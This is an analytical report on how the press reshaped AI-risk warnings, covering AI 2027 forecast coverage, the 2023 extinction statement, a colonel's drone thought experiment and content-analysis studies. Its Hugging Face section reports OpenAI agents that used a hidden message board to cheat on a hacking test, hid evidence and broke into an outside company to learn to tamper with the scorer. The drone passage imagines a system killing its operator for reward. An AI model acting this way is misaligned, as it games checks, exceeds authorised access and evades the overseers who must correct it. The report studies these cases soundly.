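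The authors are an interested party, and their charge of implied confidence fits some articles much better than others. It best fits *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), an article from the business magazine Inc that a blog reposted on 19 January. The article opens by saying that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, April 2027 is the month in which OpenBrain's safety team tries to correct Agent-3. Superintelligence arrives in December, and in one of the two endings the killing starts two and a half years later. The article could be defended on the ground that people lose control around the end of 2027, but losing control is not extinction, and it happens months after April.

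The Guardian was more careful. Its story, which the Irish Examiner reproduced as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, describes 2027 as a "most likely" guess, notes that some of the team had longer timelines, and presents humanity's death as "one possible ending". It also includes Kokotajlo's statement that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario. The impression of confidence comes from the opening, which says an expert has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom" and contains none of these qualifications.

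Three outlets print nearly the same sentence about the scenario, each with a different verb. In the Guardian, the scenario "envisions" unchecked AI development leading to a superintelligence that destroys humanity. In TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026), the scenario "predicted" this, and in Inc the authors "announced" it. The sentences are so alike that they probably have a common origin, which would make this a small informational cascade.

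The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* describes 2027 as the most likely year, and the project did not accuse the newspaper of implying confidence. But the headline quotes Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who had no part in AI 2027 and told the newspaper he disagreed with the scenario's timeline. Barez said that AI could be the last technology humanity builds if people do not work out how to make it safe, and he called the likelihood of that an open question. The headline leaves out the condition and puts his words beside the phrase "doom timeline", so his warning looks like part of the forecast.

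The least visible error was attributing one author's numbers to another. The new website showed dates based on Lifland's median inputs until after the articles came out. A note at the top left of the page explained this, but reporters mistook the dates for Kokotajlo's. AI Futures Project does not list Inc under this error but could have, because Inc wrote that "Kokotajlo forecasts superintelligence will land in 2034".

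### How far the forecasts moved

Someone who read only the newspapers would have concluded that the forecast had moved from 2027 to 2034, a delay of seven years. The authors' medians for the arrival of AGI moved much less:

| | April 2025 | Summer 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | end of 2029 | 2030 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years later |
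| Lifland | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 | January 2035 | 3.5 years later |

The totals follow the authors' convention of counting a bare year as its midpoint, so Kokotajlo's "2028" becomes 2028.5 and December 2030 becomes 2030.95.

The press errors can make Kokotajlo's change of mind look about three times as large as it was. Comparing the year he thought most likely in April 2025, which was 2027, with Lifland's AGI median in January 2026 gives an apparent delay of 7.5 years. About two and a half of those years are Kokotajlo's real change of mind. Another year is the gap between his most likely year and his own median when the scenario came out. The other four come from the difference between his forecasts and Lifland's, which had never matched.

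This calculation uses one milestone, AGI. The newspapers gave dates for two others, so no single number for "the delay" covers all three. Their date of 2034 was for superintelligence, which should arrive after AGI, so it does not contradict Kokotajlo's median of December 2030 for AGI. They also compared 2027 with "the early 2030s" for AI that can write code without human help, which should arrive before AGI.

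The 2034 date that the website displayed for superintelligence is also an example of the trouble with median inputs. It came from Lifland's settings, yet his own median for AGI, the earlier milestone, was January 2035. He had adjusted that median to be a year and a half earlier than the model's, which implies that the model's median was about mid-2036, roughly two years after the displayed date for superintelligence. Both dates were correct outputs, but readers had to know how the model had produced each one to make sense of them together.

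Much of the news was also old by January. Kokotajlo's median had reached the end of 2029 by August 2025 and 2030 by November, and it moved by less than half a year between November and the January articles. Lifland's forecast, if anything, moved slightly earlier in that time. The Independent presented a post by Kokotajlo on X as an explanation of the December update, but he had written it in November, before the new model came out. In the post he gave his current expectation as "around 2030". The Independent's article included that date, a superintelligence date of 2034 and "about a three-year delay". Three years is close to the authors' real change, but 2027 and 2034 are seven years apart.

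### From doomsday to retreat

Some writers had exaggerated the scenario well before January. In July 2025 a columnist for Cityview (2025), a local publication in Des Moines, wrote that AI would soon "outthink us, then kill us, the report predicts". The column quotes the passage about biological weapons accurately but exaggerates by presenting one ending as the forecast. Ross Douthat used grander language when he interviewed Kokotajlo for Interesting Times, his *New York Times* programme, calling him "herald of the apocalypse". But he said only that "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027, and that it might bring a utopia or threaten to kill everyone. Despite the religious language, Douthat conveyed the uncertainty and the two outcomes better than the columnist did.

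In January, news reports began to describe a retreat from the forecast. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) introduced Kokotajlo as a "doomsayer" who was rethinking the date of humanity's end. It said he and his collaborators were "backpedaling", but added that in their view the most dramatic risks had not vanished. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the scenario, gives a very small probability to events going exactly as described, in a passage he calls the core of his case. Kokotajlo and his collaborators could agree with that, since every added detail makes a scenario less likely, and they called theirs one of many. But the passage also refers to "AI doomsday in 2027". Like Inc, it places the extinction in the year the scenario gives for superintelligence.

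Writers also changed what it meant for the new forecast to give no date for human extinction. The original scenario had a date only because one of its endings needed one. The December model estimates when AI systems will reach certain abilities, so it has no such date. The Guardian reported, correctly, that the forecast "does not contain a guess" about this. Inc's article presented the missing date as an admission of ignorance, saying that Kokotajlo "doesn't know if and when AI will destroy humanity". NextWave AI, a newsletter, presented it as something closer to evasion, saying that the authors were "avoiding specific predictions about the destruction of humanity".

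NextWave AI also wrote that Kokotajlo and his collaborators had acknowledged that AI progress was more uneven than expected. The Guardian quoted a similar remark from Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist outside the project, who said many people were pushing their dates back as they realised "how jagged AI performance is". The newsletter may have attributed Murray's explanation to Kokotajlo and his collaborators.

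The mildest version is a summary on a news site, The Gentle Light's *Leading AI expert delays timeline for AI's possible harm to humanity*. The title is almost the Guardian's headline, with "harm" in place of "destruction". This change removes most of what the scenario claims about severity, because "harm" also covers a biased hiring program or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The summary also called 2034 a "possible horizon", where the Guardian had written that the forecast "sets 2034 as the new horizon". That wording is closer to the authors' view because it restores some uncertainty. Pages like these are examples of how rewriting works, not authorities on the forecast. Probably few people read them, and surveys and search data are better evidence of what the public understood.

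In this coverage, the softening depended on the earlier inflation, because reporters could describe a retreat only after presenting the forecast as firm. If they had described the 2025 forecast as a most likely year with a later median and a wide spread, the January story would have been that two forecasters had moved their medians later by two and a half and three and a half years. In Inc's headline, an expert predicts the end of humanity in 2027 and then changes his timeline. A reader who believed both parts would conclude that a false alarm was over. But the authors had never predicted extinction in 2027, and they still thought that superintelligence might come soon.

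The focus on dates also left little room for the cause of the catastrophe. In the race ending, people die because a company's training methods gave an AI system the wrong goals, and because a committee that had seen the evidence voted to continue. The Guardian reported that the AI wipes out humanity to make room for solar panels and data centres, which is accurate but omits the training and the vote. The Independent came closer when it reported that the AI had the goal of making the world safe for itself. Postponing the date removes most of the worry if the story is about timing, but if it is about how a committee behaves under competitive pressure, a few extra years matter only if somebody uses them. AI Futures Project made the related complaint that the speed of progress after AGI is at least as important as the date of AGI but gets far less attention.

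### The case for the newspapers

AI 2027 has a year in its title, describes its scenario as a "best guess", gives predictive accuracy as its goal and includes a table with a month for each milestone. Reporters have good reason to call that a prediction. The scenario's text also describes the progress of AI during 2027 as "roughly our median guess", then says that progress could be up to five times slower or faster. This suggests that the median guess refers to the pace of change and not the calendar year, which a hurried reader could easily miss.

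The distinction between mode and median was also hard to find. The *AI 2027* team admitted that they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently, and called the comparison "wrong, but tricky". The introduction to *AI 2027* did not explain that 2027 was only the most likely year until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Alexander's blog post had explained this on the first day, but reporters would have had to look beyond the scenario to find it. After the articles appeared, the project changed the website's default dates to Kokotajlo's, which suggests that the old display had been easy to misread.

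The authors say they wrote to each publication's contact address. Only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any error. This is weak evidence about what the reporters thought, since messages to a general address may never have reached them. The publications' side of the dispute is therefore largely missing, and a newspaper could fairly argue that it was right about the main fact, that the forecasters now expected these milestones later than they had in April 2025.

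The AI 2027 team had also deliberately accepted some of this risk. They argued that an abstract claim about a clever AI finding a way to win would have been much less useful, because specific predictions let people disagree with particular steps and check later who was right. But specific dates are also easy to turn into headlines. The team could easily have printed the medians beside the title, and newspapers could easily have added a clause explaining that 2027 had been one forecaster's most likely year.

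### The move back to earlier dates

On 2 April 2026 AI Futures Project changed its forecasts again, this time to earlier dates, in a post subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's date moved by a similar amount. The reasons included results from newly released models and a revised version of the time-horizon measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. In August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

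The April change of about a year and a half is large compared with Kokotajlo's earlier delay of two and a half years, but subtracting one from the other would repeat the newspapers' mistake, because the first concerns automated coding and the second AGI. By the standard of January, the April change was news, since the same forecasters, using the same model, had changed their minds about the same subject. There is no known report of it in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror or the Washington Post, though one may exist, and a routine quarterly update is a less obvious story than the launch of a new model. If the five outlets did not report it, readers who relied on them learned that the forecast dates had moved later but not that they had since moved earlier.

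## Four warnings and incidents compared with their news coverage

*AI 2027* contained so many dates that reporters confused them. Two years earlier, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had issued a warning without a date, probability or explanation, and reporters supplied some of these themselves. Applying the same six questions also reveals changes in the coverage of an Air Force colonel's talk, a break-in by AI agents and a researcher's resignation.

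### The extinction statement of 2023

The 22-word statement begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, a New York Times article published the day the statement was released (Roose, 2023). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Turing Award for their work on neural networks.

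The statement is clear about how severe the risk is, but about little else. It names only "AI" as the cause and gives no route, likelihood or date. A treaty, a licensing law or a larger research budget could all serve the aim of "mitigating" the risk. The statement also doesn't mention AI systems taking power, and "extinction from AI" would include a case where a terrorist used a chatbot to design a virus that killed everyone.

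Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he kept the statement short deliberately, to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. A "very large menu of 30 potential interventions", he said, "dilutes the message". This report calls a claim diluted when it becomes vaguer, but Hendrycks used the word in almost the opposite sense. He meant that a long list would scatter attention, and avoiding that meant leaving out content. Columbia Journalism Review's *John Mecklin on AI as an existential story* (2023) said more bluntly that the signatories stopped at 22 words because they don't necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it.

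This is close to a pure case of what Eisenberg called strategic ambiguity, and the person responsible explained his own motive. It is weaker evidence that growing coalitions make texts vaguer. Roose reports that a few prominent experts saw the statement first and that it then reached the big AI companies, where employees added their names. Only the drafts could show whether a longer text lost clauses as it circulated.

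The Center also published a preamble more than twice as long as the statement, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In it, the Center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement was meant to open up discussion and to "create common knowledge" (quoted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*) of how many experts shared the concern, so the signatures mattered more for its purpose than a remedy.

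CNN's media newsletter told readers that the signatories were "pleading for policymakers to erect some guardrails" and to establish baseline regulation. The 22-word statement contains no such plea. The likely source is the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), in which Hendrycks said it was "not too early to put guardrails in place". CNN in effect attributed the organiser's opinion to everyone who signed. Some signatories certainly held it, since Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation that same month. But a signatory who believed that the answer was more laboratory research had not asked policymakers for anything. The change is closest to substitution, with a specific remedy replacing a general aim, though "addition" would be more exact.

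In the newsletter, CNN complained mainly that other news organisations had been too calm, and said that some had not even put the story on their homepages. In Entman's terms, CNN was objecting to a lack of salience. Running a warning as a short item far down a page can weaken it even if its wording is unchanged.

The line under the headline of Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* says the signatories proclaimed that we are facing an "extinction crisis". That phrase is not in the statement, which refers to a risk that may never materialise rather than a crisis already under way. The body of the article quotes the statement correctly, then reports the accusation that the warning was a kind of marketing, which the Los Angeles Times (2023) also considered. Critics who want to call a statement hype can use an inflated paraphrase, and the people who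 signed the milder original then have to answer for it.

Some of the inflation began with the organisers, whose press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The headline turned a comparison of how much priority the two risks deserve into a comparison of their size. Roose stayed closer to the text, writing that the technology "might one day" pose an existential threat. He also accurately noted that researchers sometimes stop short of explaining how AI would cause such disruption. But his background paragraph mentions misinformation and the loss of millions of white-collar jobs, so readers looking for that explanation could settle on two harms that have little to do with extinction.

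### The drone that attacked its operator

A much more vivid warning followed two days later. Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had spoken in late May at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023) gives his account at length. In his telling, a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision and sometimes refused to let it strike. The drone killed the operator. After the trainers taught it that killing the operator cost points, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it from attacking.

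The story describes a small-scale AI takeover. Someone rewards a system for the wrong thing, and the system learns that the person who can veto its actions is keeping it from the reward. Hamilton said the lesson was that nobody should discuss AI without discussing ethics.

He also said "we were training it in simulation", and the Society's report of the conference referred to "one simulated test", in a passage that Willison (2023) quoted on 1 June. No such test had taken place, so the first journalists to cover the story accurately reported a false statement. In the headlines Channel 4 collected, Vice said a drone "Goes Rogue" and kills its operator in a simulated test, Insider said one "tried to attack" its operator, and Fox News added that it destroyed the control tower. Vice's article drew tens of thousands of interactions on social media within hours.

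All three headlines mentioned the simulation, but some people who shared the story did not. One tweet, quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), said the Air Force had trained a drone that started attacking its operators after they told it to stop. Only a screenshot attached to the tweet indicated that nobody was hurt. The conference speaker had described a thought experiment as a simulation, and people on social media could now mistake it for a real event.

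Hamilton corrected the story on 2 June, telling the Society that he "mis-spoke" and that it was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, denied that the service had run any such simulation and said his comments appeared to have been "taken out of context". Her explanation is hard to reconcile with his quoted words, which describe a training run in the first person plural. IEEE Spectrum later attributed the story to a misquote combined with a thought experiment. This changed the correction slightly, because Hamilton had blamed his own wording, not the reporters'. Full Fact said it could not check every simulation the Air Force had run and did not know where the thought experiment came from.

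The correction spread quickly among professional outlets. Vice changed its headline to say that the official "misspoke". Al Arabiya's *US Air Force denies reports of AI-controlled drone simulation that ‘killed’ operator* (2023) led with the denial on 2 June. In *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), Defense One told military readers that the colonel had been describing a thought experiment. PC Gamer reversed its original claim in the headline *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, but the page's URL still describes the drone going rogue and killing its operator.

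Copies of the story were harder to correct than the original articles. On the day of the correction, an Instagram account posted a video in which the YouTuber Philip DeFranco told the story as fact, according to Tuquero's (2023) PolitiFact check, *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, which rated the claim false three days later. DeFranco may have recorded the video before Hamilton's retraction. Another Instagram post, from 2 June, showed Vice's first headline in a screenshot, which Vice could not edit. The post was still up on 6 June, when Dillard (2023) compared that headline with the new one in *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation*. Axbom (2023), a blogger, wrote on 4 June that he was already seeing people use the debunked story in writing and in talks, though this is one person's impression.

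Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had set up the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that the retractions came very quickly but that "the damage was done". He said people who already distrusted the military's use of AI went on thinking that what the story described could have happened. Nobody in these accounts counted how many people saw the story and how many saw the retraction.

In his correction, Hamilton says that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that a drone turning on its operators was "a plausible outcome". He withdrew the test as evidence but still argued that it could happen. PolitiFact reported both points, but someone who read only that no drone had turned on its operators might conclude that there was no danger.

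Specialists disagreed about how plausible the scenario was. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, told DefenseScoop that systems trained by reward often do surprising things, but usually by taking instructions literally. His example was a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris just before it would have lost. He thought such systems rarely understand their situation well enough to turn on their controllers. Scharre still considered the scenario a good thought experiment, and Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University said she was glad that people like Hamilton worried about such cases.

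Hamilton had told the story to show how an armed AI system could go wrong. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities, told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment "should increase confidence" in the department's ability to develop and deploy AI safely. His reading has some merit, since organisations that imagine failures are better placed to prevent them. But it repurposes Hamilton's warning about military AI, or comes close to doing so, by treating it as a reason to trust the military with the technology.

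### The break-in at Hugging Face

By July 2026 reporters had a real incident to cover rather than a hypothetical one. OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face while taking a test of their hacking skills. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

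About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of them joined. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others sought answers to particular tasks, or resources the group could share. The agents also mistakenly feared that the scorer would fail anyone who had obviously cheated. They hid evidence of cheating, but only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

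The investigators took these apparent motives from the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. That reasoning is the best evidence available, but it may not be a full account of what drove the agents.

Fortune called the incident a "rogue AI attack" in its headline, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), and said in a photo caption that the agents had "escaped" OpenAI's control. The Washington Examiner put the number of attackers first in its headline, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Neither headline gives a reason for the attack, and most people would assume the agents were hostile.

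Little in the two headlines is wrong, however. Wijk and colleagues write that the agents "coordinated a multi-day hack", so a newspaper could call the attack coordinated without exaggerating. "Rogue" is more ambiguous. It can mean that the agents did something nobody had authorised, which is true, or that they had turned against people, which the investigators did not find. The caption is ambiguous in a similar way. The agents were outside OpenAI's control for some days, but people stopped them, so this was not the severe loss of control that the *International AI Safety Report* describes.

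The Examiner reported in its third paragraph that the agents on the message board wanted to get past a common hacking evaluation. It also wrote that 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. It seems to have confused the attack with the whole period the investigators examined, 7 to 13 July, which began with the cheating.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first reported that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. Journalists who wrote this before the investigation reported the company's account faithfully, but that account is now out of date. The difference matters little for Hugging Face but a lot for anyone trying to prevent another break-in, because locking up the answers would not stop an agent from breaking in to find out how the marking works.

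The agents were trying to cheat on an exam, not rule the world, and a report that leaves this out makes the incident resemble a rebellion. But the standard argument that AI could take over requires only an ordinary goal, not a wish to rule, and here hundreds of agents attacked an outside company to score well on a test. A headline that dismissed the incident as mere cheating would understate its seriousness as much as "rogue" may exaggerate it.

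The alarm came from an investigator as well as the press. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the investigator called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one before something worse. The investigators' joint report is drier, so a newspaper quoting the blog would sound more frightening than one quoting the report, though both would be quoting the same expert accurately.

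The investigation proposed no remedy because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the breach and the company's safeguards and repair plans. Elsewhere, The Decoder reports, METR has proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones. Forlini's article was headlined as an account of what OpenAI had still not disclosed, which is a fair way to report an inquiry with so much outside its scope.

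### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

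This covers more of the six questions than the 22-word statement of 2023. It includes an actor (self-improving AI), part of a route (a race between two named companies), an outcome and a date, but its only indication of likelihood is the word "could". Its first sentence is a claim about what people believe, so it could be true even if those people are mistaken about AI.

Reporters changed the warning in several ways. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 September that "some working on AI development" believe the technology "could threaten human life" by the end of the decade, and PBS ran much the same text. The word "some" is arguably an improvement, since not everyone who builds AI expects it to kill people. "Threaten human life" clearly weakens the warning, because the phrase also describes much smaller dangers, such as a car with bad brakes.

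The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), by contrast, presented the risk as a fact and only the companies' irresponsibility as Coxon's opinion. It wrote that he was worried by their pursuit of a technology that "poses existential risks to humanity". It explained "self-improving" in plain terms, as AI that could become too powerful for humans to control. It also reported his one request, that other employees rethink their work.

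Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) calls Coxon a whistleblower, a word that usually means someone who exposes hidden facts, but summarises his post as a broad view that the technology could end humanity. The article also reports that he left two months before he would have received his first equity. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". It is therefore harder to accuse him than a chief executive of using such warnings as a sales pitch.

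The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* warned readers that Coxon's argument was more specific than the summaries suggested. He had said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it operates under, not that it was fake.

His former colleagues supported him, though their statements differed in ways that are easy to miss. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and estimated the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Lichtenberg reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, echoed the account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate".

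Coxon's deadline was the end of this decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's forecast covered the next ten years. A reporter who combined the two and wrote that Anthropic's own expert sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction by 2030 would be attributing to Hubinger a forecast he did not make. The endorsements are direct evidence for the post's claim that people at Anthropic hold this belief, but weaker evidence that the belief is right, since people who expect danger from AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety.

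In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport quotes enough of Hubinger's post to show that it is a warning, but his title presents it as a threat and makes the company the actor instead of the AI. Newport could reply that a company comes close to threatening people when it builds a product that it expects might kill everyone. But that is an argument about Anthropic's conduct, and Hubinger had not announced an intention to kill anyone.

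Fortune's first-day report, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), put Coxon's most quotable phrase in the headline, and the post kept spreading. Axios counted over 115 million views on 9 September. Fortune (2026) counted over 150 million a day later and complained that posts like this leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". That description is reasonable for readers who do not work at an AI company, because the warning offers them no remedy.

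Lichtenberg compares the first 100 million views with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's May 2024 post announcing his departure from OpenAI, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly one million views. View counts don't measure how many people read the posts, let alone how many were persuaded. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical and looks to timing, including public anger over data centres, to explain the gap. But in the line he quotes, Leike was criticising management for letting safety culture take "a backseat to shiny products", while Coxon wrote that people might die and said by when. That difference in wording may explain part of the gap, and so may the summer's news. PBS reminded readers that both companies had recently admitted their models had broken out of test environments.

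Lichtenberg also reports that politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. These details warrant some caution because they come from a single Fortune article. Its journalists used generative AI as a research tool, although an editor verified the information.

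One post was thus used to support a pause, a treaty and a ban, and to express fear without proposing any measure. Calling all of this repurposing would require knowing that Coxon opposed these aims or did not share them, and his reported request was addressed to his fellow employees. A pause or a treaty would at least slow the race he complained about. The ban is further from what he said, since a model can be out of control without being superintelligent. Lichtenberg writes that Sanders "has been working" on his legislation, so the post may have added support to a plan that already existed.

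Lichtenberg thinks these reactions show that the Overton window, the range of positions people can voice in politics without losing standing, has widened. Two senators and two British politicians are a small sample for that claim, but they show that a politician in September 2026 could repeat an extinction warning and expect to gain by it, or at least to lose nothing.

### The four cases side by side

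All four stories were famous, some of them because of the changes described here. Fact-checkers seldom examine careful reports of careful warnings. Cases chosen this way can show that a kind of change occurs, and sometimes who made it, but not how often it occurs.

| | Extinction statement (2023) | Drone story (2023) | Hugging Face break-in (2026) | Coxon's resignation (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
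| What acts | "AI", not further described | An armed drone | About 700 OpenAI agents under test | Self-improving AI |
| Route | None given | It earns points for kills and removes the person who can forbid them | Agents trying to cheat on a test attack an outside company | A race between two companies |
| Severity | Human extinction | One operator's death, in an imagined case | A breach that people stopped | Everyone dies |
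| Likelihood | None given | "Plausible" | It happened | "Could" |
| When | None given | None given | July 2026 | By the end of the decade |
| Remedy | "Global priority", with no measure named | Discuss ethics whenever discussing AI | Outside the investigation's scope | AI company employees should rethink their work |
| Main changes in the retelling | CNN added a plea for regulation; Popular Science made the risk a "crisis" | A hypothetical became a simulated test, and in some posts an apparent event | Headlines left out the motive | "Kill us all" became "threaten human life"; Newport's title made a warning a threat |
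| Kind of change | Substitution (loosely); inflation | Inflation, begun by the speaker; later repurposing | Possible inflation, depending on the sense of "rogue" | Dilution; substitution |

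## What studies of large news samples show

To find out what is typical of AI coverage, researchers use content analysis, in which they collect thousands of articles, sort their contents into categories and count how often each category appears. So far, they have learned more about which AI risks journalists cover than about how accurate the coverage is.

### How often existential risk appears

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, searched a worldwide news database for 41 terms such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition". They kept English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by national news outlets without paywalls. This gave them 42,853 articles from 27 countries, 43 per cent of them American. They used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described effects of AI, summarise each harmful effect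 in one sentence and categorise each summary. It found 47,731 harms in 16,312 articles.

The researchers grouped the harms into 12 broad categories and analysed the six that the model was best at finding:

| Category | Share of articles that mention a harm | Share of all harms |
|---|---|---|
| Societal (such as job losses and political deception) | 50.6% | 31.1% |
| Legal and rights-related (such as privacy and bias) | 32.9% | 19.2% |
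| Cognitive (such as over-reliance and loss of creativity) | 14.2% | 7.0% |
| Content safety (such as abusive or violent material) | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 1.2% |

One article can count towards several rows. The existential category covers human extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and the researchers' examples also include misalignment and loss of control. It ranks fifth among these six categories and ninth among all 12 by number of harms. The study's abstract ranks content safety above cognitive risks, but the results show the reverse. The percentages in the middle column leave out articles that mention no harm. Existential risk appears in about 2.8 per cent of all 42,853 articles, though some of those articles may have little to do with AI, since the search terms included "virtual reality" and "weapons system".

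To check the model, two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand. They agreed with each other almost perfectly, but GPT-4o scored only 0.60 against their coding on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. It did better on existential risk, finding about 36 of the 38 summaries the researchers had put in that category, although it wrongly added about 12 others. The instructions printed in the paper mistakenly define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, which is part of the ethics category. If GPT-4o received that text, it probably went by the category's name. The hand-coded sample suggests the mistake had little effect, because the researchers classed 3.6 per cent of its harms as existential, almost the same as the model's 3.5 per cent for the whole collection.

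Existential risk appeared in 9.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 per cent of those from left-leaning ones. In Australia and New Zealand the figure for right-leaning outlets was 23.1 per cent, but the sample contained very few articles from these outlets.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos looked at politics more closely in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They used the same database and period but covered only six countries: the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. GPT-4o sorted the harms in 12,385 articles into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications. The model scored 0.90 on a hand-coded sample of 300 harms. The two studies probably share many articles, so they do not confirm each other independently.

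The MIT classification puts extinction and loss of control in the same domain as chatbots whose safeguards break easily, "AI system safety, failures and limitations". About 20 per cent of the American articles mentioned a risk in that domain, but far fewer may have discussed a takeover.

For the American comparison, the researchers used 7,893 articles from 69 outlets and took each outlet's political leaning from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. On AI safety, right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about systems that don't work reliably. The evidence for this contrast is thin, because the researchers illustrate it with quotations and do not count how many articles fit it. Only 5.8 per cent of the American articles, about 460, came from the right-leaning group.

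The figures for misuse show more clearly how such counts can hide different fears. Misuse of AI appeared in 43.1 per cent of right-leaning and 36.2 per cent of left-leaning articles, but the right-leaning outlets feared that the government would "make AI woke", while the left-leaning ones feared that extremists would use AI to spread far-right propaganda. The total for misuse would stay the same if a journalist replaced one of these threats with the other.

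### More talk of danger, with less detail

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied single sentences using frame semantics. A semantic frame, which is narrower than a frame in Entman's sense, is a type of situation, such as a warning or a theft, with roles for the people and things involved. In one of their examples, "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the software identifies the Warning frame from the word "warning". It then labels the artists as the Speaker and the use of AI-generated images as the Topic. The frame would be the same if Yoshua Bengio were warning about extinction. After the software has labelled thousands of sentences, researchers can count how often AI appears in a warning without reading every article.

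One study examined 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Software labelled 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. After the launch, the share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and the Warning frame's share of all frames tripled.

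Two people then read 400 sentences with danger frames, half from before the launch and half from after. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from specific dangers such as fraud. But very broad or unspecified threats, such as "AI risks" or "AI dangers" with no explanation, also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent of the sentences according to one reader and from 16 to 30.5 per cent according to the other.

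This looks like dilution, but the method cannot establish it. The software skipped sentences that referred to AI only as "it", so it would have missed any explanation they gave of a threat mentioned earlier. Ryazanov and colleagues also did not compare the articles with the warnings behind them. Their sample ended on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement. That statement gives no cause, so a newspaper that quoted it word for word would have added to the count of unspecified threats.

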